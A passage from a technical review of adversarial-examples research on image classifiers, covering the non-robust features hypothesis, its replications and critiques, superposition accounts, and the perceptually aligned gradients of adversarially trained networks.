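$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations, which is an L2 ball in the experiments, and "inf" means taking the perturbation that pushes the feature furthest towards the wrong label. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. It helps predict the label on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make it favour the wrong label.

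In the toy problem with ε = 0.06, the definitions give these values:

| Feature | Clean accuracy | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 95% |
| One weak feature | 51.2% | 0.03 | −0.03 | 48.8% |
| Average of 10,000 weak features | 99.87% | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.13% |

The average is the most useful feature in the table and also the least robust. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for its correlation with the label, so it doesn't favor the strong feature over the average. Adversarial training favors the strong feature because its loss depends on the features' values under attack.

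Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found similar features in real photographs, using simple linear patterns to tell trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. None of his initial patterns was both useful and non-robust, but the sum of the least robust ones was, with each pointed towards the label it weakly favored. He also found that the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is too loose, because a blend of a robust, useful pattern and a non-robust, useless one also satisfies it. Ilyas and colleagues accept this.

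### Filtering a training set

Nobody can list the features of a deep network and delete the non-robust ones. The first experiment gets around this by using an adversarially trained network as a filter, on the assumption that such a network relies mainly on robust features. The procedure for CIFAR-10 is as follows:

1. Train a network adversarially with an L2 limit of 0.5. Let g(x) be the list of numbers in its second-to-last layer, from which the final layer computes the answer.
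2. For each training picture x with label y, pick another training picture at random, without regard to its label.
3. Change the random picture by gradient descent, in 1,000 steps, until its g is as close as possible to g(x).
4. Store the result with the label y.
5. Train a new network on the stored pictures in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test set.

The starting picture is chosen at random so that it has nothing to do with y. Features that the filter network ignores stay roughly as they were in that picture, so the new network can learn little except the features that the filter uses. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

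| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original pictures, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Pictures filtered through the adversarially trained network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Pictures filtered through an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

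The distances are in L2. Spread evenly over a picture, 0.25 comes to roughly one of the 255 steps in every pixel value.

The third row is surprising. The new network was trained without attacks, yet it classified almost half the test pictures correctly under attacks that reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to under 5%. The result held against attacks of up to 2,500 steps. It also held when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, so the pictures were not simply a code for the filter's parameters. The control gained almost no robustness, which rules out the procedure itself as the cause.

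The new network is still far less robust than an adversarially trained one. Part of the shortfall comes from distribution shift, because filtered pictures differ from real ones. At ε = 0.25, the new network's robust accuracy was 62.49% on filtered versions of the test pictures and 48.27% on the originals.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) use the filtered set as a counterexample to the claim that one ingredient of training, such as the optimizer, the architecture or an excess of parameters, causes vulnerability regardless of the data. The network trained on the filtered set had all of these ingredients and still came out fairly robust. Engstrom and colleagues don't claim that the data alone is responsible, since a feature in the data does harm only if a network can learn it.

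### Learning from wrong labels

The filtering experiment suggests that removing some features makes networks more robust. It gives little information about whether those features are worth anything for ordinary classification. For that, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the labels look wrong:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. For each picture x with label y, choose a target class t.
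3. Search the norm ball around x, with an L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, for the picture that the network most strongly assigns to t.
4. Store that picture with the label t.
5. Train a new network on the stored pictures in the ordinary way, and test it on unmodified test pictures with their true labels.

In the conference version of the paper, Ilyas and colleagues illustrate this with an image of a dog. After the attack, the image still looks exactly like a dog but is now labeled "cat", and only the perturbation is related to cats. A person who learned to identify animals from this dataset would identify them incorrectly.

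The outcome depends on what the perturbations contain, and Engstrom and colleagues describe two possibilities. A network might be oversensitive to certain patterns that carry no information about real cats. The new network would then learn patterns that don't help it classify real pictures, and it would score about as well as a blind guess. Alternatively, real cat pictures might also contain those patterns, in which case the new network would have learned something true about cats.

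The model scored far better than chance. "Random" in the table means Ilyas and colleagues drew the label t at random for each picture. "Shifted" means they gave each picture the label of the next class on the list, so all pictures of one class received the same wrong label.

| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
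| Shifted | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gets 10% on CIFAR-10. Results on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, are harder to interpret because 118 of its 203 original classes are dogs. If its test set has equally many pictures of each original class, a classifier that always answers "dog" would score about 58%. Training on either relabelled set would not produce such a classifier, since "dog" is not an especially common label in either, but the CIFAR-10 results are safer to rely on.

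Shifted labels are a harder test than random labels. Engstrom and colleagues explain why with a single feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by up to 0.1. The feature is robust because a change of 0.1 can't flip its sign. With random labels, half the pictures labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature averages zero. The attack then moves the average to +0.1 for pictures labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog". A network could learn the feature from this weak correlation and then do very well on real pictures, where the feature is +1 or −1, without using any non-robust features.

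With shifted labels, every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog, so the feature is about −0.9 on those pictures. A network that learns the feature associates negative values with cats and gets real cats wrong. Robust features therefore lower the network's test accuracy, and it can do well only if non-robust features outweigh them.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, confirmed this leak by training a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures using only ten features that he could prove were robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy on real test pictures after training on random labels, but only 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on shifted ones. The 23.5% is a lower limit, since better robust features might leak more. Goh compares it with a total of 88%, which seems to be the Restricted ImageNet result; the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. The random-label results therefore overstate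 what non-robust features can do alone, and the 43.7% from shifted labels is the more reliable figure.

Another control supports the same reading. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the shifted set using an adversarially trained network instead of the ordinary one. An attacker can rarely change such a network's answer within the ball, so the perturbations should carry little information about the target class. The researchers then scored the new networks against both the true and the shifted labels.

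| Network used to make the shifted CIFAR-10 set | Test score with true labels | Test score with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the perturbations came from the adversarially trained network, the new network learned what a person would learn, that dogs have the next label on the list. When they came from the ordinary network, it mostly ignored the visible dog and learned from the invisible pattern, although the visible dog predicted the training label perfectly. This result may exaggerate how much networks rely on such patterns in normal training, because the attack searched for the strongest evidence of class t that would fit in the ball, and natural pictures may contain the same evidence in a weaker form.

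The result also held on a second test set, CIFAR-10.1, a later set of pictures that other researchers collected to check CIFAR-10 results. The network trained on shifted labels scored 44% on it, and the one trained on random labels scored 55%.

The experiments don't show that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that do not, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different explanation. Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to claim that bugs play no part, only that fixing them will not be enough.

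### Why adversarial examples transfer

Non-robust features could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which had surprised Szegedy and colleagues. Since the features belong to the data, two networks that learn from the same kind of data are likely to pick up many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses them will fool both. Tsipras and colleagues note that any classifier trained on a fresh sample of the toy problem will rely on the weak features, so moving them all against the label fools every such classifier.

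Ilyas and colleagues tested this on real networks by making a shifted-label set with a ResNet-50, a common image network, and training five other architectures on it. If an architecture learns well from this set, it presumably tends to pick up the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50, so attacks made for the ResNet-50 should transfer to it more often. As predicted, the architectures that reached higher test accuracy after this training were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained in the ordinary way instead.

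Five architectures are a small sample, and the pattern could partly reflect some other similarity between networks. Nakkiran's result makes the explanation more convincing. He constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer, and networks trained on them do not become good classifiers, as one would expect if the examples that transfer are the ones that contain useful features.

### Two ways of measuring distance

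The experiments leave open why a useful feature would be fragile in the first place. Ilyas and colleagues answer this for a simple case, in which each class is a cloud of points with a normal distribution:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_*,\, \Sigma_*)$$

The clouds for +1 and −1 have opposite centers, μ and −μ, and the same shape, described by the covariance matrix Σ. The learner estimates the center and shape from data and assigns a new point to whichever cloud makes it more likely, given by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Because of the inverse, the classifier gives most weight to directions in which the data varies little, where even a small difference is strong evidence. An L2 limit restricts the attacker's steps equally in every direction, so a step that is short in L2 distance can be very long by the classifier's measure. This mismatch makes the classifier vulnerable. The paper proves that, for a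 fixed total amount of variation, the harm is smallest when the data varies equally in every direction and the two measures agree.

Suppose, for example, that the data has two directions. In the first, the class centers are at +1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and in the second, they are at +0.3 and −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The classifier's weights are then 1 and 30. Its accuracy is 99.9%, but an L2 perturbation of 0.6 reduces that to about 0.6%, because 0.6 is six standard deviations in the second direction.

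Adversarial training changes the shape that the learner ends up with. Ilyas and colleagues show that, for small enough ε, it finds the true centers but learns the covariance

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

where I is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, and λ falls as ε grows. In effect the learner pretends that every direction is noisier than it is. This makes the most difference to the quiet directions. With λ = 2 in the example, the weights become about 0.54 and 0.52. Clean accuracy falls to about 90%, and accuracy under the same attack rises to about 67%.

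Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on how people choose to measure perturbations. The second direction is good evidence, and it counts as non-robust only because they chose L2. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a fundamentally human phenomenon. Training a network for accuracy does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over any other pattern that predicts equally well.

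### Why the basic-science argument rests on this result

The relabelling experiment depends on the norm ball. Because the perturbation has to stay within ε, the picture still shows a dog, and whatever the new network learns about cats must come from something people overlook. Without this limit, the search could turn the dog into a cat, and it would be no surprise if the network then learned about cats. The experiment also needs a worst-case search, since random noise of the same size would carry no information about cats. The filtering experiment needs an adversarially trained network. Both experiments therefore rely on tools that the field developed for its toy problem.

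In both experiments, the experimenters perturb the pictures themselves to control which information a network can learn from, so no attacker is needed. Gilmer and colleagues' question about which real system is in danger therefore does not arise. The result would be just as interesting if every real attacker preferred another method, such as knocking over a stop sign.

The experiments also give some evidence of a shared mechanism, since the patterns that an attacker exploits can help a network classify ordinary pictures. The evidence is weaker on how much a network's accuracy on ordinary pictures depends on these patterns. That accuracy fell by about ten points when the new network learned from pictures filtered through the adversarially trained network, but the control filter alone lowered it by more than seven points, so most of the loss may be a side effect of filtering.

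The finding has interested people outside security research. Buckner, a philosopher who reviewed this research in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, asks whether such features are proper objects of scientific study or only artefacts of how deep networks process data. The question matters to scientists who use networks to find patterns in nature, because they have to decide whether to discard a pattern that predicts well but that no person can make sense of.

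The norm ball may not have been the only way to reach this finding. In the discussion that followed the paper, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, the lead critic from 2018, reported that networks can learn to classify pictures from their high-frequency component alone, the fine detail that changes quickly from one pixel to the next. A simple image filter can isolate that detail. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result as another case of networks learning from data that looks meaningless to people. So researchers could have learned without a norm ball that networks use predictive patterns people don't notice, but it took the relabelling experiment to connect those patterns to adversarial examples.

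## Has the non-robust features explanation held up?

The relabelling experiment showed that the perturbations from a standard attack can contain real information about the target class. It left open how many adversarial examples work this way, and whether the patterns are in the pictures or only in the way a certain kind of network processes them. Critics soon took up both questions, and in August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with a reply to each from Engstrom and colleagues.

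### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The usual attack changes a picture in whatever direction raises the score of the target class, and that direction may contain genuine evidence for the class. Nakkiran gives the example of a dog that the attacker wants the network to call a plane. The attack may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To find out whether an attack could succeed without such evidence, he trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points and searched the norm ball for a picture x′ that makes this combined loss small:

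$$L\big(f(x'),\, t\big) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i(x'),\, y)\big]$$

The first term is small when the target network f gives the wrong label t, and the second is small when the ten other networks f_i still give the true label y. Any change that pushes all the networks toward t raises the second term, so the search avoids it.

He tested the resulting images on a network not used in the search. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, labelling each attacked image as the next class and training a new network on the set.

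| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the target network | Fools a fresh network | New network's test score, true labels | New network's test score, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Usual, L2, ε = 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2, ε = 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

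His attack fooled its target almost as reliably as the usual one, but it almost never fooled the fresh network. A network trained on his pictures learned the shifted labels and almost nothing about the real classes. These adversarial examples exploit a quirk specific to one network. People in this debate call such a quirk a bug.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result and used it as evidence for their own view that attacks transfer when they change useful features. They report that Nakkiran's set fits the trend from their comparison of architectures, with almost no learning and almost no transfer. That is a fair reply to the objection that such bugs refute their view. But the search was designed to find bugs, so this exchange did not settle how often ordinary attacks find them.

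Nakkiran also made a data set without non-robust features. Each picture is all black or all white, with a little random noise in the pixels, and 10% of the pictures have the wrong label. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule withstands any L∞ change of up to 0.9. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of them, and an L∞ change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on nearly every test picture. The network was still robust after one pass through the data and became vulnerable later, apparently because it had to bend its decision boundary sharply to fit the mislabelled pictures. Engstrom and colleagues call this a neat demonstration that overfitting can cause adversarial examples. They add that standard networks don't become vulnerable on these pictures without label noise or overfitting, so the data still matters.

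### A definition that is too loose

Nakkiran raised the more basic objection that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. He argued that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural data. Every data set therefore has non-robust features, and we learn nothing about the data by finding them.

Goh's blended feature is a case of this. For a linear feature with weights a, under an L2 limit of ε, usefulness under attack is

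$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{\sigma_a}$$

where σ_a is the standard deviation of aᵀx over the data. Suppose a picture has one number with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and another with a standard deviation of 0.01 that has nothing to do with the label. With ε = 0.1, the useful number alone scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 under attack, so it is robust. Now add 20 times the useless number to it. The blend is still useful, at about 0.78, but under attack it scores about −1.18. It counts as a useful, non-robust feature even though its useful part is robust and its fragile part is useless.

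Engstrom and colleagues answer that their experiment excludes such cases even if their definition doesn't. If real non-robust features were blends of this kind, an attack would change only the useless part. A network trained on the shifted labels would then connect the useful part with the wrong class and fail on real test pictures. It didn't fail, so the experiment supports a stronger claim than the definition makes. The reply works, but the field still has no agreed account of what non-robust features are, and Goh calls a precise definition an open problem.

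### Learning from another network's mistakes

The perturbations may not be necessary for the surprising part of the result. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered images, with their wrong labels, scored 49.7% on the real test set.

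Wallace explains this as distillation, which means training one network on another's answers. Even wrong answers contain information about the network that gave them. In another experiment, he trained a network to read MNIST digits, used it to label pictures of clothes, and trained a second network on the pictures with those labels, so a dress might be labeled an 8. The second network had never seen a digit, but it read 91% of the MNIST test digits correctly.

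His smallest example is the most worrying for Ilyas and colleagues. He gave random labels to 32 random points, trained a small network to fit them, and trained a second network on the first one's adversarial examples. The second network gave the original label to 23 of the 32 points, where guessing would average 16. Because the labels were random, the second network can only have picked up the first one's arbitrary decisions. The networks in the relabelling experiment may also have just been copying another network.

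The second network was probably copying the first one's decisions, but copying arbitrary decisions wouldn't help on the new pictures that Ilyas and colleagues used for testing. The copied patterns must therefore predict real labels. Engstrom and colleagues say that this kind of distillation is exactly their hypothesis. In their example, a mediocre network associates green backgrounds with frogs and calls a horse on grass a frog. A second network trained on that mistake learns that green means frog, and so gets some real frogs right. They also point to Nakkiran's "bugs", adversarial examples that carry the first network's labels but teach a new network nothing useful. Wallace did show that learning from labels that look wrong is a general effect that doesn't require a norm ball. The norm-bounded experiments add the finding that an attack's tiny perturbation is enough to produce it.

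### Parts of ordinary patterns

Ilyas and colleagues gave the impression that networks detect two separate sets of patterns, one that people also use and one that is alien to them. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the patterns that people use. For example, a network may detect the texture of a dog's nose, which is easy to disturb but is still part of the dog.

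To test this, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures perturbed towards shifted labels, so that any robust feature it learned would lower its accuracy. They then tested the network on pictures rebuilt through a second, adversarially trained network, in which only the second network's robust features should predict the label. If the non-robust features were unrelated artefacts of the data set, the first network's accuracy should have been no higher than the 10% expected from guessing. It was between 11.1% and 14.3%, depending on how robust the second network was.

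That is a small effect. Scores on a nine-class version of ImageNet were higher, between 21.8% and 24.4%, and Springer and colleagues compare them with 11.1% for guessing. But they took the nine classes from Ilyas and colleagues, whose version is mostly dogs. If the version Springer and colleagues used has the same imbalance, 11.1% is the wrong baseline. The experiment makes it likely that some non-robust features overlap with robust ones, but it gives little idea of how many.

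Their results on transfer are clearer. An ordinary network correctly classified 58.3% of pictures that had been rebuilt using another ordinary network. That rose to 79.9% when the rebuilding network had adversarial training with a very small L2 limit of 1/16, and fell to 56.3% with a limit of 1. Networks seem to share slightly robust features more widely than very fragile ones. As expected, attacks designed on a slightly robust network transferred better, especially attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. This refines the earlier explanation of transfer without overturning it, because a feature that withstands an L2 change of 1/16 can still fail under the changes of up to 2 that these attacks used.

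### Other ways of training

All of these experiments trained networks on labelled pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features help networks that learn without labels. They used three such methods: contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Following Ilyas and colleagues, they made two filtered versions of CIFAR-10, one using an adversarially trained network and one using an ordinary network, and trained networks on each. They then fitted a linear classifier on top of each network and compared its accuracy with what the same method achieves on the original pictures.

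All four methods kept at least 79% of their usual accuracy with the robust pictures, but with the non-robust pictures the worst kept only 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger benchmark, training with labels on the non-robust pictures kept 65% of the usual accuracy, but the diffusion model kept 14%. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that somebody plants in training pictures so that a network will associate it with a label.

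The comparison with a backdoor goes too far, because nobody planted these patterns and they predict the labels of unaltered test pictures. Learning without labels can also be expected to miss them. In the non-robust set, a picture's visible content is unrelated to its label, and a network trained to fill in hidden patches can be expected to learn that content and ignore a faint perturbation. Its failure to learn the pattern shows that the pattern is a poor guide to the rest of the picture, but the pattern may still predict the class. The original definition of a "useful" feature required only that it correlate with the label.

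Even so, the finding narrows the original claim. Engstrom and colleagues had already said that a useful pattern in the data does harm only if a network can learn it. Li and colleagues show that the training objective strongly influences which patterns a network learns, and in their tests it mattered more than the choice of architecture. If so, adversarial examples depend on the training task as well as on the images.

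Li and colleagues also reran the filtering experiment with AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks. After ordinary training on the robust set, a network kept 18.9% accuracy at an L2 limit of 0.5, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. But accuracy fell to 8.2% without random flips and crops during training. When they made the robust set with an L∞-robust network and attacked with an L∞ limit of 4/255, training with labels gave 3.5% accuracy and contrastive learning gave 0.2%. They infer that robust features in the data are not enough to make a model robust, and that the models must have weaknesses of their own.

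### How many adversarial examples are bugs?

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, offer a way to count the bugs that Nakkiran had shown to exist. They train four more copies of the network under attack from different random starting points, and average the copies' answers into a single function f̄. If an attack changes a pattern in the data that all such networks use, f̄ should change its answer too. They measure this with the Jensen–Shannon distance (JS), which compares two sets of probabilities:

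$$\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\bar f(x),\, \bar f(x')\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{JS}\big(\bar f(x_1),\, \bar f(x_2)\big)\big]}$$

The denominator is the average distance between two unmodified pictures, one from the original class and one from the target class. A score near 1 means the attack affects the other networks about as much as a real change of class would. A score near 0 means the attack barely affects them, so it probably exploits a bug. The last column of the table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that score below 0.10.

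| Network under attack | L∞ limit | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks that look like bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary training on robust pictures | 8/255 | 2.0% | 9.6% |

At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, almost no successful attack on an ordinary network looks like a bug, which supports Ilyas and colleagues' explanation. Bugs matter mainly when the perturbation limit is very small or the network was adversarially trained.

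Two further results suggest that the distinction is real. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured attacked pictures. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, while examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and mostly went back to the true label. They also tried sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its parameters change slightly. At 3/255 this cut the share of bugs from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the average perturbation needed to disturb the shared features stayed at about 3/255, compared with 13/255 after adversarial training. This is good evidence that the two weaknesses have different causes.

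Crawford and colleagues also respond to Li and colleagues on the filtering experiment. If networks trained on robust pictures failed because of a separate weakness, most attacks on them should look like bugs, but at 8/255 fewer than 10% do. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the networks learned non-robust features again. A dataset of robust pictures can't force a network to process them as the adversarially trained network did, so ordinary training finds fragile patterns in them again. This supports the role of non-robust features but weakens the original reading of the filtering experiment, in which the filter was supposed to have removed them.

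### Too many features for the space

A different line of work starts from how networks store information. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, studied small networks that have to represent more features than they have dimensions. A layer with 20 numbers can keep only 20 features fully separate, each with its own perpendicular direction. It can store 100 if their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. If each feature i has strength a_i and a direction v_i of length 1, then a network that looks for feature j in the layer's activity h finds

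$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The interference that other features add to a feature's reading is usually small, because most features are absent from any given input. But an attacker can turn up many of them at once. If 900 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising each by 0.01 is a change of only 0.3 in L2, but it raises the reading for j by 0.9. In the toy networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

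*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, extends these experiments in both directions. They trained 30 toy networks, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied how often the features appeared. More superposition generally meant more vulnerability, though vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training then reduced superposition. In ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders worked better on more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. A many-step attack also raised the number of active features in the last layer from about 126 to 351.

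They think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but concede that they can't test this by directly changing superposition in a real network. Their evidence from real networks also fits the non-robust features explanation, which theirs is meant to replace. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store, and superposition falls as a side effect. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that superposition doesn't always fall. The paper estimated how many features a layer holds, and reported that adversarial training reduced the number when the task was hard for the size of the network, but could increase it when the task was easy.

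The most careful test comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. Because the rule is known, the researchers can check that an attack leaves the true answer unchanged. They derived the best possible L2 attack from the overlaps between classes. The attacks that gradient descent found matched it closely, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and a random perturbation scores 0. As networks arranged their features more similarly, the success rate of attacks transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%.

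This matters because both sides had treated transfer as a sign of a real pattern in the data. Here attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data pack their features in similar ways. Crawford and colleagues' measure would count such attacks as exploiting non-robust features, even though they come from how the networks compress their inputs, so it may undercount bugs.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to ordinary image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues found the predicted structure in attacks on vision transformers, another kind of image network, mostly after inserting a narrow layer before the final one. They claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this evidence consists of correlations between attacks and overlaps in the final layer, which is more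 indirect than the toy results.

### Artefacts and regularities

Buckner's 2020 review connects these patterns to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle" of induction. An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Yet people expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green, because they have a sense of which categories are natural. A network that predicts well using categories no person can perceive raises the question of whether people should trust that sense. If they shouldn't, some sciences may be able to progress only by using features that people can't understand.

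Buckner argues that before scientists trust such features, they have to separate real patterns that only an alien kind of perception can pick up from artefacts of deep learning. One of his examples of an artefact is a lens flare, which comes from the way light passes through the camera and is not an object in the scene. It can still help with prediction because it indicates a bright light nearby. Predictive success therefore can't settle whether a feature is an artefact, and he calls for a theory of the artefacts that deep networks produce.

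Later experiments give mixed evidence on whether non-robust features are real regularities in the data or artefacts of the networks. The features predict labels on new pictures, and different architectures trained on the same labels share them, as one would expect if they were real regularities. But they lose much of their value when the training method changes, and superposition could lead networks to produce them while compressing their inputs, which fits an artefact better. They may depend on both the data and the network, as a lens flare depends on both the scene and the camera. A biologist who finds that a network predicts a disease from a pattern people can't see could check whether networks trained in a different way find the same pattern.

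### What survives

The central observation has replicated. Networks trained on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures with shifted labels scored 43.7% on real test pictures for Ilyas and colleagues, 23.7% and 33.2% for Nakkiran, 21.9% for Springer and colleagues, and 33.4% for Crawford and colleagues. Guessing gives 10%. The effect is real, but its size is uncertain because these groups used different networks and perturbation limits. Standard attacks do change patterns that help classify ordinary pictures.

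Several broader claims hold only in a narrower form. Some adversarial examples are bugs, so the original paper's title is true of only some of them. Non-robust features depend on the training objective as well as the data, and at least some of them may be parts of things that people also see. The filtering experiment did not remove all non-robust features from the pictures. Researchers also still disagree about why networks respond so strongly to such small changes. There is some evidence for each of the explanations based on the geometry of the data, sharp decision boundaries and superposition, and none of them rules out the others.

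Research behind a disputed explanation can still be justified if the disputes teach people something, and these did. Nakkiran's attack produced adversarial examples that behave differently from the usual kind, and Crawford and colleagues found a treatment that affects one kind and not the other. Nakkiran also points out that the shifted-label result matters for security because it implies a new attack on training data, in which someone imperceptibly changes every training picture, leaves the labels correct, and makes the trained network systematically confuse the classes.

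But this success supports some parts of the field more than others. The original experiments needed no network more robust than those that adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues described it in 2017, could already produce. The long effort to raise robust accuracy by a few more points contributed little to them. Most of the evidence comes from tiny photographs in ten classes, and most of it concerns adversarial examples themselves. That is enough to pass the test of producing a surprising finding, but it is weaker evidence that the same mechanism causes the mistakes networks make when nobody is attacking them.

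## What did robust models teach about representations and human vision?

Mądry and colleagues developed adversarial training as a defense, but it also changes how networks behave when there is no attacker. In 2018 and 2019, a group at MIT that included Mądry argued that robust networks represent images in a more human-like way than ordinary ones. If they are right, research on norm-bounded robustness would matter to people who study vision or build image software, even if they don't care about adversarial examples.

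We might expect this because adversarial training makes a network ignore small changes to the pixels, which people also ignore. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) describes robustness as a prior, an assumption that the designer builds into a network about which features it should use. The paper compares it with convolutional layers, which engineers introduced so that a network would recognize a pattern anywhere in the picture. But two systems can ignore the same small changes and still differ in what else they ignore, so the claim needs evidence beyond robustness itself.

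### Gradients that people can read

Researchers can draw the gradient that attackers follow as a picture of where small changes would affect the network most. Tsipras and colleagues did this for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, only scaling and clipping the gradients. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object. Researchers now call such gradients perceptually aligned.

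A linear model gives some idea of why this happens, because its gradient is just its list of weights w, up to scale. Suppose the trainer uses the hinge loss, a standard loss for two-class problems. Leaving out the usual penalty on large weights, training against an L∞ attacker then amounts to

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w^\top x + \epsilon\,\|w\|_1\big)\big]$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. The attacker's whole effect is the last term, which charges the model ε for every unit of weight. A pixel therefore earns its weight only if its average correlation with the label is larger than roughly ε. Tsipras and colleagues checked this on a classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training dropped every pixel below a threshold and cut ‖w‖₁ from 41.08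 to 13.69. What remains is a cleaner picture of the strokes that distinguish the digits.

They also followed the gradient much further than any attack used in training. For CIFAR-10, they trained with an L2 limit of 0.314, then searched for the worst picture within 4.7 of the original. For Restricted ImageNet, the limits were 1 and 40. The result often looked like a picture of another class when the network was robust, whereas an ordinary network produced what looked like a noisy copy of the original. Training within the small limit had therefore changed the network's behavior far outside it, where nobody could have trained it directly because the true class changes too.

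### Running a network backwards

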